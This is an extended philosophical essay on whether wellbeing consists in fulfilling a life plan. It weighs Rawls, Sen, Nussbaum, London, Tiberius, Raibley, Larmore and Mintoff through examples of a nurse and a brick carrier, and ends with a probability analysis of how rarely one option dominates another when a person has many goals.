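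A list of this kind sets out what a government owes people, not what makes a life good. Someone may have all ten capabilities and waste them, while a woman who lacks political rights may still write great poetry and love her friends, though her government owes her the vote. The encyclopedia nevertheless cites Nussbaum alongside philosophers who hold that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. On the reading in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, however, she doesn't derive her list from human nature, because her approach is "evaluative and ethical from the start". The paper adds that it is unclear what level of each capability a government must secure. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the list as a measure.

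Sen does not object to lists. He helped to develop the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. But he declined to fix one final list for every purpose. A list for measuring extreme poverty can be much shorter than one for judging a whole constitution. A list may also need to change with conditions. Sen thought it reasonable for India in 1947 to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. After the internet arrived, he thought communication mattered a great deal. He also objected to theorists settling the list by themselves, because people come to understand what a capability is worth partly by discussing it in public.

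Nussbaum replied that a theory of justice has to specify which freedoms matter, since some are trivial and others are harmful. She treats her list as open to revision, which brings her closer to Sen than their dispute suggests. Her stronger reason for wanting a list in advance is that public discussion depends on what people ask for, and the most deprived people may ask for very little.

### Learning to want less

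The social theorist Jon Elster explained this with the fable of the fox and the grapes. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. If only his wants count, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for not giving him any. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a preference or goal that someone has lowered to fit poor circumstances.

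Elster distinguished the fox's change of mind, which happens without his noticing, from a deliberate decision to want less. A Stoic who trains himself not to care about money knows what he is doing and why. Rawls's mathematician, who gives up an aim once he learns it is impossible, is also responding to a reason. So when a person drops an aim she can't achieve, her circumstances haven't necessarily damaged her.

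Sen was concerned with how adaptation affects measurement. He cited a 1944 survey of an area near Calcutta, taken the year after the great Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought the widows were, if anything, the more deprived group, and had learned to expect less. We can't tell from the answers alone whether he was right, since they would look the same if the widows really had been healthier. The best practical argument for a common list is that we need a separate measure, such as a medical examination or a record of what people eat, to tell the difference.

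Nussbaum described a woman called Jayamma, who carried bricks for decades at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. The women did the heavy carrying for less pay than the men, and only men could move up to more skilled work. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and would stay.

Imagine a woman in the same job who has a clear plan. She wants to feed her children, stay out of debt and have her neighbours' respect. She has thought about these goals, and she achieves them year after year, which takes skill and courage. She has therefore fully enacted her plan. She also can't read, her back hurts all the time, and she has never considered doing the skilled work herself.

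Something seems to be missing from her life, but a helper who measured her life by her plan would find very little to improve. Reading lessons would not advance her three goals unless they led to better pay. Rawls's suggestion that happiness depends partly on the proportion of one's aims that one achieves makes the problem worse, because she could raise that proportion by giving up whatever she failed at. A helper could identify her illiteracy as a problem by using London and Heidari's separate basic minimum, but not by using the plan alone.

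### Does informed choice bring the list back?

A plan theorist will reply that a plan sets the standard for a person's good only if she would form it freely and with good information. Rawls's ideal chooser knows the relevant facts and examines where her desires came from. If the brick carrier learned that women elsewhere do the skilled work, and that the only reason she had never wanted it was that nobody had allowed her to do it, her goals might change. This requires only facts about the world and about herself, so the theorist doesn't need a list yet.

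But facts may not be enough, because she might already know that women do this work elsewhere and feel no interest in it. Elster's account suggests a further test: would she still feel that way if the job were really open to her? But almost everyone would fail this test about something. The nurse might have wanted to be an astronaut given the chance, and nobody thinks her life is going badly because she settled for midwifery. The plan theorist can treat the brick carrier's lack of this option as a deprivation, and the nurse's as an ordinary limit, only with a view about which options people should have.

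The word "freely" requires something similar. Someone can hardly form a plan freely if she is too hungry to think about next year, or if her husband will beat her for raising the subject. She also needs enough education to imagine living differently. These requirements make a list, though a short one. It covers what people need in order to plan and leaves open what they should plan for, so it doesn't imply that knowledge or friendship is good for someone who has considered it properly and doesn't want it.

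The philosopher Serene Khader thinks this misdescribes most people with adaptive preferences, because it treats them as bad choosers. A woman who eats after her husband and sons may know that she is hungry. She may do it because her place in the household depends on it, and given her alternatives she may be right. Khader therefore thinks a preference should worry us if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably change it if she could examine it under better conditions. This definition depends on an account of basic flourishing, which is a list of goods, although Khader wants people from different cultures to work out the list together and keep it minimal.

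Khader is right that many deprived people reason well, but this also helps the plan theorist. If the hungry woman wants to eat and gives up food to keep her home, then food is already among her goals. Going without it is a loss by her own plan, and the problem is that all her options are bad. Even when someone has stopped wanting more, Khader's third feature relies on what that person would want under better conditions, much as Rawls's view does. The two views disagree mainly about a person who knows the facts, has had real alternatives, and still doesn't want something on the list, which is the same dispute as the one over counting grass.

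A helper therefore can't take a plan at face value when its owner has had very few options. She has to look at the options too, and for that she needs some kind of list of goods.

### Comparing what people have to work with

Rawls's primary goods are also a list, one that avoids judging anyone's plan. A theory of justice has to determine who benefits from a social arrangement and by how much. This requires a public metric of advantage, as *Higher-order interests* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains. The primary goods are the basic liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that go with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the institutions that let people feel that they and their plans have worth.

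In *Social unity and primary goods*, Rawls (1982) limits this metric to questions of political and social justice, and says that the list depends on a conception of the person. He thinks that the difficulties of comparing people in questions of justice are moral and practical, and don't come from our inability to see into other minds, as economists in the utilitarian tradition had thought. He imagines one man who is content with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Even if we could measure their satisfaction perfectly, Rawls argues, we shouldn't give the second man more money, because citizens can take responsibility for their aims and adjust them to the share they can fairly expect.

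A fixed list of goods favors the brick carrier, because her claim doesn't depend on whether her wants are modest or expensive. She has less income than the men at the kiln and no free choice of occupation, and an observer can establish both facts without asking whether she minds.

Sen objected that Rawls's primary goods are the wrong measure of advantage, because people differ in what they can do with them. A man who can't walk may have the same income and rights as his neighbour but be able to do much less, since he has to spend part of his income on getting around. A woman needs more food during pregnancy. Sen accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism for treating goods as advantage itself and ignoring the relation between goods and people.

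London and Heidari's model accounts for such differences through its terms for personal characteristics and social conditions. Researchers who follow Sen call these conversion factors, and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* also includes environmental ones. A bicycle greatly expands what someone can do in the Netherlands, where cycle paths are common, but is of little use in a desert.

Rawls answered that he was first working out principles for citizens whose abilities fall within a normal range, and that legislators could deal with illness and disability later. He also doubted that a society could agree on how to compare people's capabilities. Anyone can check a person's income, but it is much harder to establish what that person could have done with it. Rawls may be right when the task is designing a tax system. But a helper usually knows the person she is helping, so she has no good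 reason to ignore that he can't walk.

### London's answer: basic and personal interests

In *For the Common Good*, a book about the ethics of medical research, London uses both the plan and the list. He argues that everyone has two sets of interests. Personal interests come from a person's own plan. A gym membership or a subscription to a literary magazine is valuable to people whose plans it fits, and may be worthless to others. Basic interests are shared by everyone, and consist in being able to develop and use one's intellectual, emotional, social and physical capacities so as to form, pursue and revise a plan and have meaningful relationships.

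London takes this distinction mainly from Rawls, as Bhatta (2023) observes in *What can philosophy do for medical research ethics?*. For Rawls, a "higher-order" interest is an interest in being able to pursue one's other interests. A stockbroker and a sculptor may have no goal in common, but each can see that the other needs to be able to choose a way of life and to change it later.

On London's account, children take over values from their parents and friends without questioning them, and many people first examine their values after a trauma or the end of a relationship. This makes basic interests more important, since someone who has inherited a life plan can make it her own only if she can revise it.

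The brick carrier's basic interests are not met, even if her personal interests may be. Nobody taught her to read, and the rules of the kiln keep her from using abilities she may well have. London counts discrimination as a threat to basic interests alongside injury and disease, and he thinks people need more than formal freedom and equality. So he can say that she is badly off in a way that matters to everyone, while leaving her to decide what her life is for.

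Philosophers who disagree about other things can accept this division. London finds versions of it in Rawls, Finnis, and Charles Taylor, who gives obligations to the community a certain priority over individual rights. But the division isn't neutral between all ways of life. London holds that no commitment or membership may destroy a person's ability to reassess it, and some parents in closed religious communities would not want their children to have that ability. He also excludes plans that deny others the same standing, such as a white supremacist's. Someone who thinks obedience is better than choice will see the list of basic interests as contestable too.

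Basic interests also leave out much that a list of goods would include. Bhatta points out that it is unclear how London's account of research applies to fields such as physics and mathematics, whose results may have no direct connection with anyone's basic interests. If knowledge is good in itself, a new theorem has value even without such a connection.

In *Review of For the Common Good*, MacKay reports that London thinks basic interests allow rough comparisons of welfare between people but not precise ones, because how bad a health outcome is depends on the plan of the person who suffers it. A stiff knee is worse for a mountain guide than for a novelist. MacKay replies that health economists already make comparisons precise enough for setting priorities. They use quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as one and a year of poorer health as a fraction of one. He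 concedes that the methods for calculating the fractions often rest on different views of wellbeing.

Both can be right. Quality-adjusted life years let a health service compare two treatments for stiff knees across thousands of patients, but they don't show what the guide loses by having a stiff knee. A common list is therefore easiest to measure where it describes what people need for almost any plan, and is least informative about how well a particular plan is going.

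MacKay also worries that London's theory would probably favour the people who are worst off. Giving them absolute priority can be very expensive and leave little for anyone else. A health service with a limited budget would need a further rule for deciding how much to spend on bringing one person up to the minimum when the same money could help a hundred people just above it.

### Choosing to go below the minimum

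Some people put their health at risk to pursue their plans. A chemical engineer handles substances that could blind her, and medical researchers sometimes catch the diseases they study. London argues that taking such risks can be in a person's own interests, because health is only one of the things she cares about and isn't "sovereign" over the rest. Doctors therefore can't claim to know what is best for her merely because they know what is best for her health.

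But London limits what researchers may offer volunteers. They must remove every unnecessary risk. If an illness threatens a volunteer's basic interests, they may offer him only care that at least a reasonable minority of experts would count among the best available, even if he would accept worse care for the sake of science. They may ask him to accept some extra risk to his basic interests, but no more than society allows in comparable activities. London suggests volunteer firefighting as a possible comparison. He rules out hang-gliding because hang-gliders may enjoy the danger, whereas a medical trial would be more attractive without any risk.

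London applies these limits to institutions that act on society's behalf, not to everything a person may do on her own. The same distinction applies to the writer who chooses an exhausting job over a healthier one. She may choose it, and her friends may help her move, but an employer who designs a job that will ruin the worker's health can't excuse himself by saying she wanted it.

The hardest choices are those that can't be undone. Someone who fasts can eat tomorrow, but a hermit who gives up all company for thirty years may lose the ability to live with other people, and so the ability to revise her plan. London's theory gives weight both to her plan and to her interest in being able to change it, and here the two conflict. He says that commitments must not compromise the ability to reassess them. This suggests that a friend should at least help her keep the option of returning, though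 it doesn't follow that anyone may stop her from going.

A helper also has to tell such a choice apart from an adaptive preference, mainly by finding out whether the person had an option above the minimum and knew what it was like. The hermit may have left a comfortable life in town, while the brick carrier had no better job to refuse. If the kiln then opened its skilled work to women and she still said no, she might be too tired to start again, expect the men to make her miserable, or be unable to picture herself doing the work. A helper would learn more from a month's trial at the new job, with her old one kept open, than from asking her what she wants.

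## The case against an overall plan

A month's trial at the skilled job would help the brick carrier because people can't work out beforehand everything that is good for them, and have to learn some of it by living. Some philosophers go further and deny that wellbeing is the enactment of a plan for a whole life. One group still judges wellbeing by a person's own aims and values but doesn't require her to have arranged them into a plan. Another thinks that planning gives a distorted picture of how a good life goes.

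### Values without a plan

In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius defends a value fulfilment theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she succeeds, over time, at the things she values. Valuing something is more than wanting it. A woman who values being a parent arranges to spend time with her child, enjoys that time, and is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital. She also considers how she is doing as a parent when she judges how well her life is going.

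A value counts towards a person's wellbeing only if it suits her emotionally, she can realise it together with her other values, and she sees it as making her life go well. Someone with anorexia may value being thin above everything else, but this conflicts with her health and eventually with staying alive, which she must do to fulfil any value. Tiberius can therefore say that pursuing thinness is bad for her without appealing to a good she doesn't care about.

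Success is partly a matter of fact, so a father who believes he is close to his children may be wrong. But a person also has to keep caring about what they pursue. If the nurse qualifies as a midwife after she has stopped caring about midwifery, she has reached a goal without fulfilling a value.

Tiberius's theory is close to the plan view, whose defenders might say that a set of compatible values, some more important than others, already amounts to a plan. The two views differ in how they assess the life of a man who loves his friends, his allotment and his work as a joiner, does well by all of them, and has never asked himself how they fit together. On Tiberius's theory, his life is going well. A plan theorist has to find an implicit plan in what he does, as Royce would have, or appeal to a plan he would have made if he had thought about it.

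Tiberius also doesn't expect anyone to have a single best life. A young person might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker. After twenty years of practising law, she has different prospects, because her choices have closed some options and opened others.

Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, builds a similar theory around the agent, a person who runs her life by her own values. He thinks that to do well, a person must have values, actively realise them, and have the physical and mental qualities that make her likely to keep realising them. She values something when she has a favourable attitude to it, such as desire, enjoyment or love, and stably identifies with that attitude. Identifying with an attitude means taking it to represent who she is and wants to be, and treating it as a reason for what she does.

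Parfit's addict wants his injection every morning but doesn't identify with that desire, so satisfying it does him little or no good. Raibley also gives the more ordinary example of a diner who, for a minute, wants ketchup more intensely than anything else. But nobody thinks of a desire for ketchup as part of who they are. The addict's case would be harder if a drug made him identify with his craving. Raibley concedes that the daily injections could then benefit him, and thinks that any theory based on people's own attitudes has to accept something similar.

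Raibley requires that success be secure. Suppose two writers finish equally good novels, but one is healthy and cheerful while the other is so exhausted that a single setback would have stopped her. Raibley thinks the healthy writer is better off, and not only because she will probably write more. He counts health and a reasonable amount of happiness as directly good for a person, since they are part of being disposed to succeed. So the brick carrier's back pain is bad for her even if none of her goals concerns it, but her illiteracy is bad for her only if it makes her success less secure, for instance because a moneylender can cheat her.

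This disposition is not obviously good in itself. If the healthy writer never meets a setback, her spare strength looks more like insurance she didn't need. But Raibley does capture how close a successful person may be to collapse, which a record of achieved goals leaves out.

Three years later, Raibley revised the approach in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013) in response to several objections, including one about self-sacrifice. A mother who values her daughter's education takes a second job to pay the school fees. If realising her values is always good for her, she seems to have sacrificed nothing. Raibley had earlier answered that she does make a sacrifice if the job does enough harm to her health, her happiness or other things she values. The same objection applies to the plan view, and its defenders could give the same answer, provided that the mother's plan contains something besides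 her daughter.

### Whether the aims must be worthwhile

In *The role of well-being*, the legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz (2004) describes wellbeing as "a wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals". A brilliant surgeon who hates surgery fails this test because he isn't wholehearted. The man who counts blades of grass is wholehearted and successful, but he passes only if counting grass is a valuable goal.

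Raibley classes this as a hybrid theory, because it combines the person's attitudes with a standard of worth that doesn't depend on them. His own theory has no such standard. He points out that people can value running a marathon or owning a house near the water without any opinion about whether these things are objectively worthwhile. He also thinks it is an advantage that his theory doesn't have to explain what objective worth is. Tiberius allows that people can value the wrong things, but she means wrong for them, given their temperament and whatever else they care about. If counting grass suits the man and doesn't interfere with anything else he values, she and Raibley should both accept that he is doing well.

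Raibley tests his theory on an imagined person who lives alone in a bunker, is fed through tubes, and presses a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of her brain. She values nothing else, and she is very good at it. Raibley argues that without company or a changing environment she would probably lose the ability to think about who she wants to be, and so to value anything. This may well be true of human beings, but it is a prediction about psychology. If one such person kept these abilities, Raibley would have to say that she was flourishing.

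Raz avoids that result, and his view is also closer to how people think about their own aims. The nurse would probably give up midwifery if she became convinced that it wasn't worth doing. It doesn't follow that she gains nothing if she wrongly believes it is worth doing and never finds out, and this is where Raz and Raibley disagree. But Raz's condition is less demanding than a fixed list of goods, because it rules out worthless aims without requiring anyone to pursue knowledge, friendship, or any other particular good.

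### Love, surprise and the present

In "The Idea of a Life Plan", a chapter of *The Autonomy of Morality*, Charles Larmore attacks a tradition running from the ancient Greeks to Rawls. He thinks the idea that a life should be the object of a plan is "false to the human condition".

Larmore's best-known argument is that being surprised by a good "of which we had no inkling" is part of what makes life worth living. Someone moves to a city for work and falls in love with a neighbour, or discovers at forty that she loves teaching. A loose plan can leave some things open, such as whom to marry. But *Once in a Lifetime* (2019), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on the debate, explains that, in Larmore's view, a person changes her plans to fit a real surprise.

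Larmore also argues that nobody knows enough to plan a whole life. A person's idea of her own good draws on her experience so far, so it leaves out whatever she has yet to discover. He adds that she may later rightly reproach herself for having been prudent instead of following her passion.

Michael Slote, another American philosopher, wrote that people regard love as indispensable to a good life but don't usually take steps to get it, because it is largely outside their rational control. He also described an academic without tenure whose husband has a permanent post in the same city. If she decides now that she will live apart from him should she fail to get tenure, she may begin to withdraw from him. If she decides now that she will stay, she may put less energy into her work. Either plan can do damage before she needs to carry it out. This seems a stronger objection than the one about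 love, since it applies even to people who can predict perfectly what they will want.

Steinfath accepts that people in modern societies have to plan. He objects to a life consumed by plans, which he thinks distorts a person's relation to her past, future and present.

Rawls suggests that someone who has planned rationally need never reproach herself. Steinfath calls this a fantasy, because people don't choose the family or society they are born into and can't give reasons for everything they took over from them. They still have to accept these things as part of their lives, and sometimes take responsibility for them.

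Thinking of life as a series of ends distorts the future. Once a planner has achieved one end she needs another, and Steinfath thinks this is likely to lead to burn-out. The planner also tries to shape the future to suit the preferences she has now, or expects to have, although living will change her in ways she can't forecast.

Meanwhile she misses the present, because she is always thinking about the future. Steinfath points out that goals can serve the present instead. A man may train for a race mainly because he enjoys spending his mornings that way, and hardly mind whether he runs it.

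Steinfath's alternative to an overall plan is "ways of being", which include virtues such as generosity, roles such as being a mother or a teacher, and tastes such as a love of opera. A person usually becomes generous gradually, without deciding to, and never finishes. She also couldn't have fully imagined beforehand what it would be like. Steinfath draws here on Aristotle's distinction between making something, which ends when the thing exists, and activities that are their own end. Someone can be a good teacher every day, before any exam results arrive. On this account, people still make plans, but their plans depend on who they are.

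Much of this applies only to plans made up of targets. The nurse's plan includes staying close to her father, which she can't complete. A life plan can also include ideals, so a defender of the plan view can add being generous or being a good teacher. Steinfath's better point is about what to pay attention to. If the nurse is short with her father every time she visits, she is only nominally carrying out the plan.

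### Mintoff's defence of planning

The Australian philosopher Joe Mintoff (2009) replies to five objections: that nobody can plan love, that nobody can plan surprises, that the world changes too much, that people's values change too much, and that only dreary people would plan their lives.

Mintoff first explains how several aims can make up one plan. An athlete could swim two kilometres, cycle fifty and run ten without thinking about how each affects the others. If she paces each with her total time in mind, she is doing a triathlon. A man with a career and a family can likewise decide how far to pursue each in light of the other. He has no equivalent of a total time to measure how well he is balancing them, but Mintoff thinks people make reasoned comparisons every day without a common measure.

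Mintoff's main argument for planning also starts from everyday life. Someone with several things to do in a day decides roughly which matter most, because otherwise she risks doing all of them badly. The same reasons apply to planning a life, where more is at stake.

On love, Mintoff distinguishes between what motivates a person and what she would allow. A child eats sweets because she likes them, while her father would stop her if they were doing her harm. Her eating is subordinate to his concern for her health, but his concern isn't why she eats. In the same way, a woman can love someone for his own sake and still be ready to end the relationship if it would wreck her life. People also do more to find love than Slote suggests. They go on dates and, as Slote himself remarks, avoid joining the French Foreign Legion. Mintoff thinks love that ignores such considerations is dangerous, even if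 some people consider it the best kind, and compares it to being too spontaneous to notice the edge of a cliff.

This shows that love can fit into a plan. But in Mintoff's example the plan mostly serves as a veto, and what is good about the relationship comes from the love.

He answers the objection about surprise by pointing out that people can revise their plans, for example after a conversion experience. He also thinks Larmore overrates surprise, because a good thing matters more than the delight of discovering it, and it would often be better to have known about it from the start. Late discoveries may even bring sadness, since there are more good things than anyone has time for. This argument is persuasive in the case of a woman who finds out at sixty that she would have loved physics, but less so in the case of a parent getting to know her child, because there was nothing for her to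 know about earlier.

Larmore himself suggests a reply to the objection that the world is too unpredictable. People could limit their aims to things that luck hardly affects, as the Stoics did with virtue and the Epicureans with tranquillity. Mintoff rejects this reply because the Stoics had to say that a good man could be happy on the rack. He argues instead that doctors, reliable institutions and other people's promises make an ordinary life predictable enough to plan, at least for those who live in a stable society and are not too poor.

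He calls his answer about changing values "conservative reflection". A person starts from the ready-made lives her society offers and judges them by values she has mostly inherited. She then chooses one, perhaps slightly altered, as long as she doesn't prefer another. A couple wondering whether to have children can look at friends who have them. They won't know in detail what being parents is like, but they can still make a sensible choice when they have to.

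Mintoff restricts this advice to people with real options, and says that for people in grinding poverty or a rigidly traditional society, the most sensible thing may be to let the world dictate their plan. The restriction matters a great deal for the brick carrier. In the ready-made lives around her, women carry the bricks, and her inherited values lead her to accept that this is how things are, so conservative reflection would send her back to the kiln. Philosophical Disquisitions raises a milder version of the same worry. Its author, who had never planned his life, found himself in a conventional rut in his mid-thirties and suspected that people who don't plan fall into an "off the shelf" life.

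Larmore calls children who plan their lives "a dreary lot". Mintoff considers whether this is true of adults too, perhaps because planning shows a fear of uncertainty. He answers that nobody thinks a craftsman weak for wanting control over his materials. He grants that most people plan in a halting and rather unattractive way, and that a virtuoso who always did the right thing without deliberating would be better off. But few people are virtuosos, and a bad improviser may not know that he is bad. Mintoff says the weakness of Slote's academic lies in planning too early. This reply defends planning in general but leaves open when she should decide.

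Before arguing for an overall plan, Mintoff accepts that some people without one may live as well as anyone who has one. His examples are an easy-going man who acquires a job, a wife and children without much forethought and finds that they all suit him, and a woman who lives as unpredictably as a good jazz musician plays, and does it well. Mintoff claims only that it is wise to have a plan, because most people can't count on the man's luck or the woman's talent.

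So Mintoff defends planning as a method. Even if his defence succeeds, it doesn't show that wellbeing consists in enacting a plan, and it even counts against that view, because the easy-going man has a good life without a plan. Mintoff also ends up fairly close to Larmore, who doesn't object to making plans for a few years at a time.

### Whether a hypothetical plan escapes the objections

Rawls can explain the easy-going man's success because he measures a person's good by the plan she would choose, even if she never makes one. Kraut, in a review of *The Autonomy of Morality*, uses this point to answer Larmore. A mother who did not plan for her son to become fascinated by beetles would have done so if she had foreseen it and it had needed planning, and on Rawls's view that is enough to make it good for her.

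The reply works even when surprise is part of what makes something good. Friends can plan a surprise party for someone because they know she will enjoy not having expected it. Rawls's ideal chooser could likewise choose a life in which the person living it falls in love unexpectedly. Because this chooser is fully informed, ignorance and an unpredictable world aren't problems either.

Changing values are harder to deal with. Tiberius observes that people's values change profoundly once they have children, and that many of them could have had good lives without children. Someone with complete information about both lives still wouldn't know whether to compare them by the values she has now or by those she would acquire as a parent. Any transformative choice, meaning one that changes what the chooser values, raises the same difficulty.

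Rawls's solution also has a drawback. Steinfath notes that the plan starts as a way of organising activities over time but becomes a timeless judgment about a life. Raibley also objects to idealised theories in general, because a fully informed version of a person might be so unlike her that its preferences would be a poor guide to her good.

A helper can only guess at such a plan, so she has to work with the person's current values. London and Heidari's model illustrates the problem. Suppose the nurse goes to the distant city for her course, joins a choir on a whim, and loves it. Music was never one of her goals, so she never rated it. The formulas don't count the choir as a benefit unless it serves another goal or she revises her values to include it.

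### The circularity charge

In *Justice, Agency, and the Good*, a doctoral thesis on Rawls and Sartre, Pawlett-Howell (2024) argues that a person's good can't consist in her life plan, because when she plans, she only extends what she already takes to be good. The nurse, for example, already cared about births and about her father before she tried to fit both into her life.

Rawls could answer that careful deliberation can correct what a person takes to be good, as when his mathematician gives up an impossible proof. But the mathematician needs other values to decide what to do instead. Deliberation can correct any one of a person's values, but only by relying on others. This is as legitimate as testing one belief against another, but it means that the values don't come from the plan.

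A plan theorist can still say that the nurse's plan explains why midwifery, rather than farming, is good for her. Tiberius and Raibley would say that valuing already explains this, since she cares about midwifery and identifies with it in a way she doesn't with farming. They have less to say about what happens when the course and her father compete for the same three years. The fact that she values both doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other. She has to decide, and her decision then affects what would count as helping her. The charge therefore refutes the claim that plans make things good, but plans keep a smaller role in settling how a person's values fit together.

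### What a helper should look for

Tiberius doesn't think a helper needs a detailed picture of the ideal life. The helper needs to know the person's core values, how well the person is succeeding by them, and whether carrying on the same way will probably lead to a life in which the person fulfils them. If it won't, the helper should consider what could change, including what the person can change about herself.

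Her example is Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but has no talent for it. A friend might help her find another art, or see the creative side of something she is good at. This would work only if Jane values writing novels as a way of being creative. If she values it for its own sake, pottery can't replace it, just as hill-walking can't replace fishing for the camper who cares most about fishing.

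Tiberius advises a helper who knows little about someone to start with what nearly everyone values, such as health, friendship and security. The result looks much like a fixed list, but Tiberius holds that these things are good for a person because of that person's own relation to them. A helper can do a great deal of good for people who are ill or very poor without knowing anything more specific about them.

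Sometimes a person's values are themselves the problem, as when someone has joined a dangerous cult. Tiberius thinks a helper may discount or override them under four conditions:

1. The values are truly harmful to the person.
2. The person could change.
3. The helper has the right kind of relationship with the person, which depends on trust, intimacy, skill in communicating, and how far they share a life.
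4. The helper is in a good position to know all this.

The conditions are stricter for more intrusive help, so advice needs less justification than force. Each part of the relationship matters. For example, a divorced husband may know his former wife better than anyone and still be the wrong person to advise her, because she can no longer assume that he wants what is best for her.

A good friend may not know how to help. Joe is gay and an evangelical Christian, and his church condemns his sexuality. A friend might urge him to find another church. But Joe may be unable to stop believing that he would be damned, or may not care much about romance. He might then conclude that one of the few people he can talk to doesn't understand his faith. Tiberius argues that her theory explains why such cases are hard, and counts this in its favour. That is fair, but the same uncertainty will make it hard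 for the friend to tell afterwards whether the advice helped.

Raibley would have the helper check how secure a person's success is. If the nurse is passing her exams on four hours' sleep, he would want to know what happens when she catches flu. Someone who followed Raz would also ask whether her goals are worth pursuing. Raz denies that caring about people is just caring about their wellbeing, so a friend might have good reason to help the nurse with a cause that will make her life harder.

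Larmore, Slote and Steinfath give a helper less to measure. A helper who took Larmore seriously would be wary of a scholarship that filled every hour of the nurse's week, even if it got her qualified sooner. A helper might learn from Slote not to press her to decide now where she will live in three years. On Steinfath's account, a helper would look at how she treats the women on her ward and whether she enjoys her father's company. Progress reports from the college won't contain any of this, but a helper could find out some of it by asking the nurse what she did last weekend.

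## Comparing lives when a plan has several goals

Suppose the nurse says that her course is going well but that she hasn't seen her father for a month. Her helper now knows a good deal about how she is doing, but still can't say whether the scholarship has made her life better. To judge that, the helper would need an exchange rate between the two goals, such as how many visits a term's progress is worth. London and Heidari's model has no exchange rates, so it can't rank options that trade one goal against another, a problem that arises more often the more goals a person has.

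### How often one option dominates another

Suppose a person rates two options, A and B, on m separate goals. Assume that there are no ties, that A is as likely as B to have the higher rating on any goal, and that the result for one goal reveals nothing about the others. A dominates B only if it wins on every goal. The chance of that is (1/2)^m, the same as the chance of throwing m heads in a row. B has the same chance of dominating A, and they can't both dominate each other, so the chance that one of them dominates the other is:

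2 × (1/2)^m = 2^(1−m)

The chance that dominance ranks a given pair of options is 1/2 for two goals, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Someone with ten goals who compared five hundred pairs could expect dominance to rank about one of them.

Real ratings aren't independent. Money, good health and free time help with most goals, so an option that is better for one goal is often better for others too. If the ratings follow a bell curve and those for each pair of goals have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one of two options is better for all m goals rises to 2/(m+1). For ten goals that is 2/11, more than ninety times as high as with independent ratings.

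| Number of goals | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | The same chance if goals have a correlation of 0.5 | Average number of maximal options out of ten (independent ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1/3 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 2/11 | more than 9.9 |

Time spent on one goal can't be spent on another, so a life that goes better on one goal often goes worse on another. If success on two goals is uncorrelated, the chance that one of two lives dominates the other, meaning it is better on both goals, is 1/2. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance falls to 1/3. People also tend to discard obviously bad options early, so the choices they agonise over are mostly those where no option dominates.

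How many of a person's options are ranked depends on how finely she divides her goals, as does Rawls's proportion of achieved aims. If the nurse splits "family" into her father, her sister and the children she hopes to have, she has more goals and fewer of her options are ranked, although nothing in her life has changed. She could merge goals, but then she would again need an exchange rate, this time to decide how much her father and her sister each count towards "family".

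### Why almost every restriction breaks the rule

With ten goals and independent ratings, nearly every option is maximal. Any one rival has a 1 in 1,024 chance of dominating a given option, so the chance that at least one of nine rivals dominates it is less than 1%.

This is awkward for London and Heidari's life-plan condition, which protects every maximal option. Taking away one of a person's ten options at random, and giving nothing back, violates the condition about 29% of the time if she has two goals, 81% if she has five, and over 99% if she has ten. Offering her a random replacement hardly helps, since with ten goals it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being at least as good as the lost option for every goal.

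Almost anything a public body does takes an option away from somebody. For example, if a library starts closing at six instead of eight, a man who used to read there after work and then eat with his mother loses a combination that nothing else quite matches. New Saturday opening hours might be worth more to him overall, but if they are even slightly worse for one of his goals, the library has broken the rule. The rival job applicant case already called for an exception for people who act within their rights. If that exception also has to cover libraries, employers and neighbours, the rule will decide very few cases.

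The same arithmetic applies to help, because a new option helps a person only if it dominates an old maximal one. If the writer had ten goals, a new way of living would almost never dominate an old maximal one, however much she liked it.

A helper could decide to ignore losses below a certain size. But she would have to find out what counts as small for each goal, and a series of small losses can add up to a large one.

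### Weights, gaps and commitments

One remedy is to ask the person for weights. Suppose the nurse can choose between a full-time course in the city, which she rates 9 for midwifery and 2 for her father, and a part-time course near home, which she rates 6 and 7. Neither dominates. If midwifery has weight w and her father has weight 1 − w, the scores are:

City course: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w

Course near home: 6w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − w

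The city course is better only if w is more than 5/8, so she doesn't have to know her weights exactly. If she is sure that midwifery matters slightly more, with a weight between 0.5 and 0.6, the course near home is better. Many people can give a range like this even if they can't give a precise rate, so using a range is probably the most useful remedy in practice.

Using weights requires stronger assumptions than using dominance. The ratings must carry more information than a ranking, and the weights must stay the same in all circumstances. Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, calls the assumption of constant weights Independence and denies that it holds for the things people care about most. The nurse's case suggests why. If her sister moves in with their father, an extra visit from the nurse may matter less compared with an extra shift. She could treat "visiting him when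 he is alone" and "visiting him when he has company" as separate considerations with separate weights. But anyone can save the assumption by redescribing considerations like this, and Fardell warns that it then becomes trivial.

Another remedy is to accept the gaps. The helper reports that the nurse has gained on midwifery and lost on time with her father, and gives no overall verdict. Fardell favours this kind of report because a single score hides which parts of a life are getting better and which are getting worse. But the report doesn't tell the helper whether to offer the scholarship again. It can also hide a decline. Suppose the nurse moves from (6, 7) to (9, 2), and a year later to (5, 6). Neither move is worse by dominance, yet she ends up lower on both goals than at the start. To detect this, the helper would have to compare each new position with all the earlier ones, not just the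 last.

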